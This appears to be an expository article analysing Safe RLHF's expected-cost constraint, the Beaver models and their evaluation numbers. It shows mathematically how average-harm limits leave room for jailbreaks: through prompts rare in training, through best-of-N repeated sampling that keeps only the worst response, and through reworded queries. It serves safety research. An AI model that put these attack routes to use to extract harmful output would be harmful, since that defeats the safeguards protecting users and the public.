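# Expected-Cost Constrained Language Models Under Jailbreaks and Repeated Sampling

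## What an expected-cost constraint asks of a language model

An expected-cost constraint requires the average harmfulness of a language model's responses to stay below a limit during training. A scoring network rates how harmful each response is, and the ratings are averaged over the training prompts and the responses the model samples for them. Training makes the model as helpful as it can within that limit. A team at Peking University brought the idea to language models in 2023 under the name Safe RLHF.

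The average matters because a language model can give different responses to the same prompt. It assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats until the response is complete. A low average harm score is a sensible target for ordinary use, but some users write prompts designed to extract a harmful answer, or ask a thousand times and need only one success. How much the limit protects against these users is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

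### Fine-tuning from human feedback

Developers first train a network to continue text, mostly text from the web. All training after that is called *post-training*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the tool most associated with the rapid progress of post-training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits RLHF into two parts. First, people pick which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and developers use these choices to train a *reward model* that gives any response a score. Then reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

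Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the model departs from a *reference model*, a copy of the model from before this stage. Without the penalty, training would push the model toward text that the reward model scores too highly.

When a prompt is dangerous, a single preference label per pair of responses combines helpfulness and safety into one judgment. An annotator choosing between a safe but unhelpful refusal and a detailed but unsafe answer must decide how to weigh the two. The label doesn't record that weighting, so the reward model learns a blend of different annotators' trade-offs.

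### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two judgments made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

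From the helpfulness rankings the team trained a reward model. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. If annotators found $y_w$ more helpful than $y_l$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the labelled pairs and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half that annotators prefer $y_w$; a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

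This loss depends only on differences. Adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, so no particular score can mean "safe", and a constraint needs a score that does. The *cost model* $C(x,y)$ therefore has a second term in its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

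Here $y_w$ is the more *harmful* response of the pair. The signs $s_w$ and $s_l$ come from the safety labels and are $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one. The second term makes zero the boundary between harmful and harmless responses. A response that annotators labelled harmful adds about 0.05 to the loss if the cost model scores it at 3, and about 3.05 if the model scores it at $-3$. After training, the cost model classifies a response as unsafe if its cost is positive and safe if its cost is negative, and the size of the cost indicates how unsafe or safe the response is. Dai and colleagues interpret zero as the cost of an imaginary response lying exactly on the boundary.

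On test data, the cost model's sign matched the human safety label for 95.62% of responses in the first round of training, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. Any constraint on $C$ is therefore a constraint on the cost model's estimate of safety, which by the third round was wrong for about one response in seven.

### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues first state their goal in a strict form. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the language model, $\theta$ its parameters, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)$ the distribution of its responses to prompt $x$. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of training prompts, and write $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ for the average over prompts drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ and the responses the model samples for them. The goal is

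$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_\theta[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \;\; \text{for every training prompt } x \text{ and every possible response } y.$$

The left half is an average, while the right half is a condition on every response the model might give to every training prompt. If a model satisfied that condition and the cost model were accurate, nobody could get a harmful answer to a training prompt by asking again.

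The team then drops this condition because guaranteeing safety for all potential responses "is not straightforward using RL methods". Reinforcement learning draws some responses, scores them and adjusts the model. A sample is good for estimating an average, but it cannot rule out a bad response among those not drawn. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) add in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that enforcing the strict condition directly would mean searching a combinatorial space of possible responses, with a cost function that has no explicit formula.

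So the second version of the problem puts an average on both sides:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{J}_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{J}_C(\theta) \le 0,$$

$$\mathcal{J}_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[R(x,y)], \qquad \mathcal{J}_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[C(x,y)] + d.$$

The developers choose the number $d$, and the constraint requires the average cost to be at most $-d$. Other papers denote this limit by $C_{\text{limit}}$.

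This substitution is the expected-cost constraint, and a developer who relies on it alone cannot promise that every response is safe. Every model that meets the per-response condition also meets the average one (with $d = 0$), but a model can meet the average condition while giving some unsafe responses, because very safe ones can offset them. Peng and colleagues call this *safety compensation*.

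Dai and colleagues knew they had weakened the condition. Their conference slides, *Safe RLHF* (2024), label the new problem "relaxed" and describe $d$ as a way to overshoot the constraint. They set the limit $-d$ at 0 in the first round and at $-3$ in the next two, so the average cost in those later rounds had to be at least 3 below the harm threshold of zero. Such a margin probably makes harmful responses rarer, but it doesn't determine how rare they are, since a mean of $-3$ is compatible with many different shares of responses above zero.

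### How training enforces the limit

The team turned the constrained problem into a single objective with the Lagrangian method, a standard technique that attaches a price to violating a constraint:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \left[-\mathcal{J}_R(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{J}_C(\theta)\right].$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of harm in units of helpfulness. Training alternates between changing the model at the current price and changing the price. In each step the model samples two responses per training prompt, at temperature 1.2. Temperature controls how evenly sampling spreads over the possible tokens, and values above 1 make unusual responses more likely. The reward and cost models score the responses, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the language model toward high reward and low cost, weighting cost by $\lambda$. Then the multiplier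 moves:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, \mathcal{J}_C(\theta_k),$$

where $k$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ sets how fast the price reacts. The team estimated $\mathcal{J}_C$ from a moving average of recent cost scores.

In the third round, $\alpha = 0.04$, $\lambda$ starts at 1 and the limit is $-3$. An average cost of $-1$ is 2 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to about 1.08. An average cost of $-5$ is 2 below it, so $\lambda$ falls to about 0.92. Because of the margin $d$, the penalty on harm rises in the first case even though an average cost of $-1$ already counts as safe on the cost model's scale.

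Dai and colleagues deliberately let $\lambda$ fall, to avoid a model that becomes ever more harmless by refusing everything. They compared their method with fixed multipliers from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low values sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and moderate values (1 and 2) still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. But $\lambda$ depends only on the average cost, so once that average is comfortably below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks, and so does the pressure to reduce any remaining harmful responses.

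The penalty for moving away from the reference model applies throughout. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) includes it in the objective as $-\beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]$, where $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the output distribution of the trained model $\pi_\theta$ is from that of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Safe RLHF used $\beta = 0.1$ and took the model at the start of each round as the reference for that round.

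*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee on how likely the finished model is to satisfy its constraint, even though the constraint only limits average cost. The multiplier pushes that average toward the limit during training, but a developer has to measure the finished model's average cost to know whether it meets the limit.

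### The Beaver models

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times in a row, starting from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instructions with answers. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful responses, sometimes to the same prompt. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3, and each round used new labels and new reward and cost models.

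In the first round, the training prompts came mainly from public safety datasets. From the second round on, the researchers also did *red-teaming*, in which they attacked the current model, looked at which attacks worked, and added prompts that exposed weaknesses missing from the original data. So the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ included some adversarial prompts that the team had found against earlier versions. In their notes on two of the successful attacks, the researchers write that there is "a probability" of the model going along with the request, which describes a failure that occurs on some attempts and not on others.

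Crowdworkers then labelled responses to an evaluation set made up of prompts written for the 14 harm categories, public prompts kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. They judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. On the Elo scale, which converts pairwise comparisons into ratings, human judges put Beaver-v3 363.86 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 points above it for harmlessness.

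These results are now dated, because the models were small even in 2023 and the authors suggested moving to Llama 2. The project's web page, PKU-Alignment's *Constrained Value-Aligned LLM via Safe RLHF*, offers the code and a sample of the labelled data, which made it easy for others to build on the work. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to multimodal models in *Safe RLHF-V*.

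Liu and colleagues measured average cost, the quantity that the constraint limits, on 2,000 prompts from the test portion of BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They sampled five responses to each prompt. Beaver-v1 easily satisfied its constraint, with an average cost of $-11.64$ against a limit of 0. The costs had a spread of 10.14 around that average.

The meaning of the 2.45% figure depends on how Dai and colleagues generated the responses behind it, and they do not state the decoding method. For their plots of cost against reward, they used *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one fixed response per prompt. For the preference data, they sampled at four temperatures between 0.001 and 1.2. If the responses behind the 2.45% were greedy, the model's one fixed response was harmful for about one prompt in forty, and the figure does not measure how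 often the same prompts yield harm under sampling. If they were sampled, the figure estimates the chance of harm on one attempt, averaged over the evaluation prompts. In either case, it does not measure the chance of harm over repeated attempts by the same user.

### Two departures from the training average

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. A *judge*, which can be a person or a classifier, decides whether the jailbreak worked by labeling the response harmful or not. Safe RLHF uses the cost model as its judge during training and crowdworkers afterwards.

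The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend mostly on the choice of judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports results on three open-weight models for attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% with a judge that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% with a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The team read one model's selected responses to 50 such requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

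The *per-attempt harm probability* is the chance that a judge labels one sampled response to a given request harmful. It varies by request, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assigns each harmful request its own fixed probability.

*ASR@N*, the attack success rate at $N$, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. As Nguyen and colleagues stress, this is a fraction of requests, whereas the 2.45% for Beaver-v3 is a fraction of responses. With everything else fixed, ASR@N cannot fall as $N$ grows, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

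The constraint weights prompts by how often they occur in $\mathcal{D}$, so a prompt that is rare or absent there contributes almost nothing to $\mathcal{J}_C$, however harmful the responses to it. An attacker can choose such prompts, so the expected cost under attack can exceed the training average. Safe RLHF also trained only on single-turn exchanges, which the paper lists as a limitation, so multi-turn conversations are outside $\mathcal{D}$.

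An attacker can also choose the number of attempts. The constraint averages over responses, and the attacker throws away every response except the worst. For a chosen prompt $x^*$ and sampled responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$, success (with the cost model as judge) requires only

$$\max_{1 \le i \le N} C(x^*, y_i) > 0,$$

while training limited the mean of $C$ over prompts that somebody else picked. This second route needs no cleverness. The request can stay exactly as it was, perhaps even a prompt from the training set.

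*Best-of-N jailbreaking* usually takes both routes at once. The attacker samples the model up to $N$ times, typically with small random changes to the prompt, and stops at the first harmful response. The name comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) and is easily confused with best-of-N *selection*, in which a developer, rather than an attacker, samples $N$ responses and keeps the best one to improve quality.

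## What the constraint leaves free in a single response

A limit on average cost only loosely restricts individual responses, even without a jailbreak or a second attempt. How much it restricts them depends on the scale of the costs, how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model, the number of training samples and the choice of training prompts.

### Safe responses offset unsafe ones

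Peng and colleagues illustrate safety compensation with two prompts. The model's response to the first has a cost of $-10$, and its response to the second has a cost of 5. The average cost is $-2.5$, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe.

The same arithmetic gives the largest unsafe share that a limit allows. Suppose a share $p$ of responses is unsafe with an average cost of $a$, and the rest have an average cost of $-b$. A limit of $\tau$ then requires

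$$p\,a - (1-p)\,b \le \tau, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le \frac{b+\tau}{a+b}.$$

With $a=5$, $b=10$ and a limit of 0, up to two thirds of responses may be unsafe. Tightening the limit to $-3$, the value in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, still allows 47%. If the safe responses averaged $-20$ instead of $-10$, the same limit would allow 68%. Making refusals score as even safer helps nobody, but it lets a model give more unsafe answers under the same limit.

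This also happens in practice. Peng and colleagues began one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. They also measured a Safe RLHF model with an average cost of $-12.50$, and the cost model still classified 9.42% of its responses as unsafe.

Costs that cannot fall below zero behave better. For any threshold $t>0$, the responses costing at least $t$ contribute at least $t \cdot P(C \ge t)$ to the average, and the others cannot subtract anything. Therefore

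$$P(C \ge t) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{t}.$$

By Markov's inequality, if harmful responses cost 1 and harmless ones cost 0, an average cost of at most 0.01 means at most 1% of responses are harmful.

With signed costs the bound fails, because the cheap responses do subtract. For Peng and colleagues' two prompts it would give $P(C\ge 5) \le -0.5$, when the true value is one half. A version of the bound survives if no cost is lower than some floor $-B$, because $C+B$ is then never negative:

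$$P(C \ge t) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]+B}{t+B}.$$

For the two prompts, $B=10$ gives exactly one half. Such a floor may well exist. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) plotted the first Beaver cost model's scores for responses to 1,000 prompts and found that they appeared bounded. But the repaired bound is weak. With an average of $-12.50$ and a floor of, say, $-30$, it allows up to 58% of responses to be unsafe.

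Knowing the spread of the costs helps only a little. If the spread of 10.14 around Beaver-v1's average of $-11.64$ is a standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality (a one-sided bound that, unlike Markov's, also uses the variance) shows that at most 43% of responses have a cost above zero. The true share is probably far lower, but a developer has to count the unsafe responses to find out.

### Harmful responses at the optimum

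Compensation does not determine which responses stay unsafe. Knowing what model the training is heading toward helps identify them. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) solve the Safe RLHF problem exactly, including the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They assume that reward and cost scores are fixed and bounded, and that at least one model has an average cost strictly below the limit. Huang and colleagues had derived a solution of the same form two years earlier, for any number of constraints.

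The derivation is short. Write $r$ and $c$ for the reward and cost of a response, and charge a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost. For one prompt $x$, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r - \lambda c\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

Now define a candidate solution

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\beta}\right),$$

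where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this definition for $r-\lambda c$ and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda\right].$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the best model for that value of $\lambda$. The solution of the constrained problem, $\pi^*$, is $\pi_\lambda$ at the right value, $\lambda^*$.

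An exponential is never zero, so every harmful response that the reference model could give remains possible. This result is weak by itself, because language models give every token a positive probability regardless of training, and a developer can use a sampling rule that discards improbable tokens. The important question is how improbable the harmful responses become.

The formula answers that through odds. Take a harmful response $y_h$ and a safe response $y_s$ to the same prompt. The normaliser $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

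$$\frac{\pi^*(y_h|x)}{\pi^*(y_s|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s|x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{(r_h-r_s) - \lambda^*(c_h-c_s)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the reference model answers a dangerous request harmfully 10% of the time and refuses otherwise, so the odds of harm are 1 to 9. The harmful answer has a cost of 3 and the refusal has a cost of $-3$. The harmful answer's reward is also 1 higher, because it is more helpful to the person asking. With $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of harm by $e^{1-6}\approx 0.0067$, which reduces them to about 1 to 1,300.

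That is request A in the table below. Request B is the same except that its harmful answer earns 4 more in reward than a refusal. Each entry is the probability of the harmful answer after training, which was 0.1 before training in every case.

| Price $\lambda$ | A, $\beta=1$ | B, $\beta=1$ | A, $\beta=0.1$ | B, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.015 | $2\times10^{-23}$ | $2\times10^{-10}$ |
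| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.23 | $2\times10^{-10}$ | 0.9996 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.9996 | over 0.9999 |

Training reduces harm on a prompt only if $\lambda$ times the extra cost of a harmful response exceeds its extra reward. The same $\lambda$ applies to every prompt, so training at $\lambda=0.5$ makes A safer and B more dangerous. The constraint allows this as long as responses to other prompts keep the average cost low enough.

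At $\beta=0.1$, the value in Safe RLHF, the table shows that the exact solution makes harm either practically impossible or practically certain, depending on which side of the break-even point a prompt falls. The usual worry about small leftover probabilities therefore doesn't fit the exact solution well. Real training stops well short of that solution. Dai and colleagues made three or four passes over the prompts in each round and limited the size of every update, so their models presumably kept intermediate probabilities that the formula doesn't predict.

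The limit on average cost determines $\lambda^*$, the weight on the cost penalty. Chittepu and colleagues show that the average cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises, and that when $\lambda^*$ is positive, the best constrained model's average cost is exactly at the limit. If a model trained on reward alone would already satisfy the limit, $\lambda^*$ is zero and the bottom row of the table applies. The objective then contains no penalty for harm, and a harmful answer that scores as more helpful than a refusal becomes more probable than it was in the reference model.

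In Safe RLHF, $\lambda$ never reaches zero, because each update multiplies it by a positive factor, but it can get close. With the settings of the third round, if the average cost stayed 2 below the limit, $\lambda$ would fall from 1 to about 0.11 after 100 updates and to about 0.01 after 1,000.

The formula also shows that much depends on the reference model, because training can only reweight what that model would already produce. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that the penalty for moving away from the reference model "is exactly the problem". For harmful prompts, they put a safety instruction before the reference model's prompt but gave the model in training the prompt alone. Their baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The change reduced successful attacks relative to DPO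 but left most of them working. Across eleven ways of making harmful requests, the average success rate fell from 42.00% to 36.95% on one benchmark, HarmBench, and from 28.40% to 20.89% on 100 prompts from another, AdvBench.

### Rare responses with severe consequences

Non-negative costs rule out compensation, but they leave another gap. Suppose harmless responses cost 0 and the limit on average cost is 0.01. One possible response costs 1,000 and has a probability of one in a million. It adds

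$$10^{-6} \times 1{,}000 = 0.001$$

to the average, a tenth of the limit. Markov's inequality would even tolerate a probability ten times higher.

Training would probably never encounter this response. The chance that it is missing from 100,000 samples is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

In about nine training runs out of ten, then, no update directly penalises this response. In the rest, a single appearance adds $1{,}000/100{,}000 = 0.01$ to the sample average, which is the entire limit. A developer who estimates the response's contribution from the samples will get either zero or at least ten times the true value.

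The exact solution implies the opposite, that severe responses should disappear first. With $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=1$, a cost of 1,000 multiplies a response's odds relative to a costless response with the same reward by $e^{-1000}$. But this solution assumes training averages over every possible response, including those it never samples. In practice, the probability of an unsampled response can fall only as a side effect of penalties on other responses. Whether it does depends on how the network generalises, which the formula leaves out.

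### Cost scores and actual damage

The figure of 1,000 was also generous, because it depended on the cost model's score reflecting how severe the response is. Safe RLHF does little to train a cost model to measure severity.

Dai and colleagues interpret $\sigma(C)$ as the probability that a response counts as more harmful than the boundary case, so the score $C$ is a log-odds. A score of 5 corresponds to 99.3% and a score of 10 to 99.995%. These probabilities measure how clearly a response is on the unsafe side, and a clearly harmful response can do little damage. A plain insult might score as high as instructions that could kill thousands of people.

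The rankings add some information about severity, but only within a prompt, because annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. No term in the loss directly compares a minor harm under one prompt with a catastrophe under another. The safe/unsafe labels apply across prompts, but an insult and a catastrophe get the same label.

Those labels also have little effect on a response's score once it is well above zero. Raising the score from 5 to 10 reduces the classification loss by less than 0.007. In the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues added a penalty of 0.01 times the squared score to help the cost model generalise. If the loss consisted only of that penalty and the classification term, it would be lowest at a score near 3 for any harmful response, however much damage the response would do. The rankings move scores away from that value, but not in proportion to damage.

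Rankings can even move the zero point. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the pressure from rankings grows with the number of responses per prompt and can overwhelm the safe/unsafe labels. In its toy example, the ranking loss pushes a safe response into the unsafe region with only five responses. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, so the example is close to their setup, though it doesn't establish how often this happened in their work. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also describes cost models that flag safe responses for containing sensitive words and miss harmful ones that avoid those words.

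Severity labels would be the natural remedy, and the Peking University group has collected them. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), Ji, Hong and colleagues released 265,000 question-answer pairs, with the unsafe ones graded at three levels:

- Minor harm causes slight discomfort or a limited social impact, breaks no law, and needs only simple personal measures in response.
- Moderate harm can injure or even kill individuals and requires a government or professional agency to step in.
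- Severe harm affects groups, may involve mass casualties or large economic losses, and requires national or international resources for recovery.

A cost model with binary labels classes all three levels as "unsafe". Ji and colleagues used the levels to train a separate moderation model, which classifies exchanges so that a developer can filter them. It identified the level correctly in 85% of cases overall, but in only 64% of severe cases and 47% of minor ones. Their printed loss for the cost model still has only the safe/unsafe signs. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly says it is unclear how existing methods measure the severity of an unsafe request.

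However, when Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of question-answer pairs, the cost model's scores tracked the grades well, and its zero point fell between the lowest safe grade and the highest unsafe one. So the scores do carry information about how safe or unsafe an answer is, perhaps because the network learns from rankings under many prompts.

Averaging costs requires their relative sizes to be right, not just their order, because an average treats one response with a cost of 10 as equal to ten responses with a cost of 1. Neither the grades nor the three severity levels establish that equivalence. Someone has to decide how many minor harms equal a severe one before a limit on average cost is a limit on expected damage.

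### Prompts with almost no weight in training

So far the prompts have come from the training distribution. Most of them, taken individually, are barely constrained. Let harmful responses cost 1 and harmless ones 0, and let $\delta$ be the limit. If a prompt has weight $w$ in the training distribution, and the model answers it harmfully with probability $h$, that prompt alone adds $wh$ to the average. Hence

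$$h \le \frac{\delta}{w}.$$

With a limit of 0.01 and 10,000 equally common prompts, the right-hand side is 100, which is too large to restrict the response to any single prompt. The model could answer 100 of those prompts harmfully every time if it answered all the others harmlessly. If a prompt has no weight, the constraint allows any behaviour on it. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge a practical version of this problem when they warn that the multiplier $\lambda$ may be wrong if the prompts used to set it differ from those in deployment.

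Compatibility with the constraint doesn't show that harmful behaviour will occur. Su and colleagues try to prove something stronger, namely that an attacker can almost always find a prompt that works. They split a prompt into a *concept*, which is its subject matter, and a *query*, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

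1. The concept alone determines which responses are possible. The query changes only their probabilities.
2. After safety training, the model still gives mostly relevant responses, and the harmful ones remain among those it can give.
3. By rewording the query, the attacker can move the model's response probabilities a distance $\epsilon$ toward the harmful responses.

For a given harmful concept, let $n$ be the number of possible responses and $n_h$ the number of harmful ones. A query is a jailbreak if the total probability of its harmful responses is at least $p$. Su and colleagues want $p$ to be very small, because an attacker needs about $1/p$ samples to get a harmful answer.

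Their proof compares volumes. The model's behaviour on a prompt is a list of $n$ probabilities that sum to one, which is a point in a geometric space. Some of these points are so safe that a move of $\epsilon$ cannot bring the harmful total up to $p$. If training picked a point uniformly at random, the chance of landing in that safe region would be at most about $1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

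$$a_\epsilon = a + \sqrt{n-1}\,\epsilon, \qquad a \approx \frac{n_h - 1 - (n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

Training doesn't pick uniformly, so the proof multiplies this chance by $\gamma_s$, the largest factor by which training favours any point in the safe region over a uniform choice. The probability that training produces a model that the attacker can jailbreak on this concept is then at least

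$$1 - \gamma_s\left(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)\right).$$

If 120 of 1,001 possible responses are harmful, $p=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, then $a_\epsilon\approx 3.6$ and the safe region occupies at most about 0.017% of the space. The theorem then guarantees a jailbreak with a probability of at least 99.98% if $\gamma_s=1$, but guarantees nothing if $\gamma_s=10{,}000$, because the bound is negative.

The bound therefore depends on $\gamma_s$, which safety training is meant to make large. A method that always produced a model in the safe region would have a $\gamma_s$ of at least 5,900 in this example, which is enough to void the bound. Su and colleagues say the theorem applies unless training leaves the model "concentrated in an extremely safe area". They think such concentration is unrealistic because there are far more ways to phrase a harmful answer than safe answers that developers can write. But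 the number of phrasings doesn't determine their probability. Ordinary fine-tuning can produce a model that gives one stock refusal 99% of the time, and such a model is in a tiny part of the space.

Much of the rest of the argument depends on the third assumption. The theorem takes as given how far a rewording moves the probabilities, but an attack experiment would have to measure whether the shift is 0.05 or 0.9. The theorem also doesn't use an expected-cost constraint, so its result is the same for a constrained model as for any other aligned model. It supports a narrower conclusion, that resisting rewordings requires training to concentrate the model's probability heavily on safe responses, which a low average cost on the training prompts doesn't ensure.

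The natural reply is that training generalises. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so penalising one harmful response also changes the probability of similar responses, including responses to prompts outside the training set. The drop in harmful responses from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 supports this, since the evaluation included prompts that Dai and colleagues had kept out of training.

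In Su and colleagues' experiments, ordinary DPO had already cut the success rate of one automated attack on AdvBench from 80% to 47% and of another from 91% to 44% before they changed the anchor. These results come from greedy decoding, so they concern one fixed response per prompt. But on HarmBench, the average success rate across all attacks fell only from 44.47% to 42.00%, and five of the eleven ways of asking, including human-written jailbreaks, became slightly more successful after training.

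The theory doesn't predict how far such generalisation reaches, because its exact solution treats each prompt separately, as if a developer could set the response probabilities for one without affecting any other. In a real network, training on one prompt also changes the responses to others, in ways that depend on the architecture, the data and the order of updates, none of which appear in the formula. Helpfulness generalises too. Dai and colleagues attribute most kinds of successful attack on their models to language models' tendency to follow instructions, which training for helpfulness can strengthen. Caution and helpfulness can conflict on an unfamiliar prompt, and a limit on average cost over other prompts doesn't determine which one prevails.

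## How a small average harm rate grows with repeated sampling

Suppose 1% of a constrained model's responses to its training prompts are harmful. A user who wants a particular harmful answer can ask for it a hundred times. Whether the user gets it depends on which requests produce the harmful responses, and a limit on the average rate does not determine that.

### From one attempt to N attempts

Let $p$ be the per-attempt harm probability of a request. If attempts are independent and $p$ stays the same, one attempt fails with probability $1-p$ and all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. At least one therefore succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Averaging over requests gives

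$$\text{ASR@}N = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^N\right].$$

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for repeated attempts at mathematics problems and also applies it to jailbreaks.

Write $\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}[p]$ for the average harm rate, which is also ASR@1. It is tempting to put $\varepsilon$ into the formula in place of $p$, but that is correct only if every request has the same $p$. In general it gives an upper bound. The function $f(p)=1-(1-p)^N$ has slope $N(1-p)^{N-1}$, which falls as $p$ rises, so $f$ is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average:

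$$\mathbb{E}[f(p)] \le f(\varepsilon) = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

A concave curve also lies on or above the straight line between its endpoints. Here the endpoints are $f(0)=0$ and $f(1)=1$, so $f(p)\ge p$, and the average of $f(p)$ is at least $\varepsilon$. Together,

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{ASR@}N \;\le\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

ASR@N reaches the upper bound when every request has $p=\varepsilon$, and the lower bound when every request either always succeeds or never does.

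The range widens quickly. If the 2.45% of harmful responses for Beaver-v3 came from random sampling, ASR@100 on the same prompts could be anywhere from 2.45% to 91.6%. A small enough average can still give a useful guarantee, because the upper bound is at most $N\varepsilon$. But to guarantee an ASR@10,000 below 1% from the average alone, a developer would need an average harm rate of about one in a million.

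### Three models with the same average

Consider three models with an average harm rate of 1%:

- The *concentrated* model always answers 1% of requests harmfully and never answers the others harmfully.
- The *even* model answers every request harmfully 1% of the time.
- The *Beta* model has a different $p$ for each request, drawn from a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution. About 2.4% of its requests have a $p$ above 10%, while half have a $p$ below roughly one in 16,000.

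For a Beta($\alpha,\beta$) distribution, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* gives the exact result

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The table shows ASR@N for all three models.

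| Attempts per request | Concentrated | Beta | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 21.7% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37.3% | 99.996% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50.2% | practically 100% |

All three models satisfy the same expected-cost constraint if the requests appear equally often in the training prompts. If harmful responses cost 1 and harmless ones cost 0, each model's average cost is 0.01. If the costs are 3 and $-3$, the average is $-2.94$.

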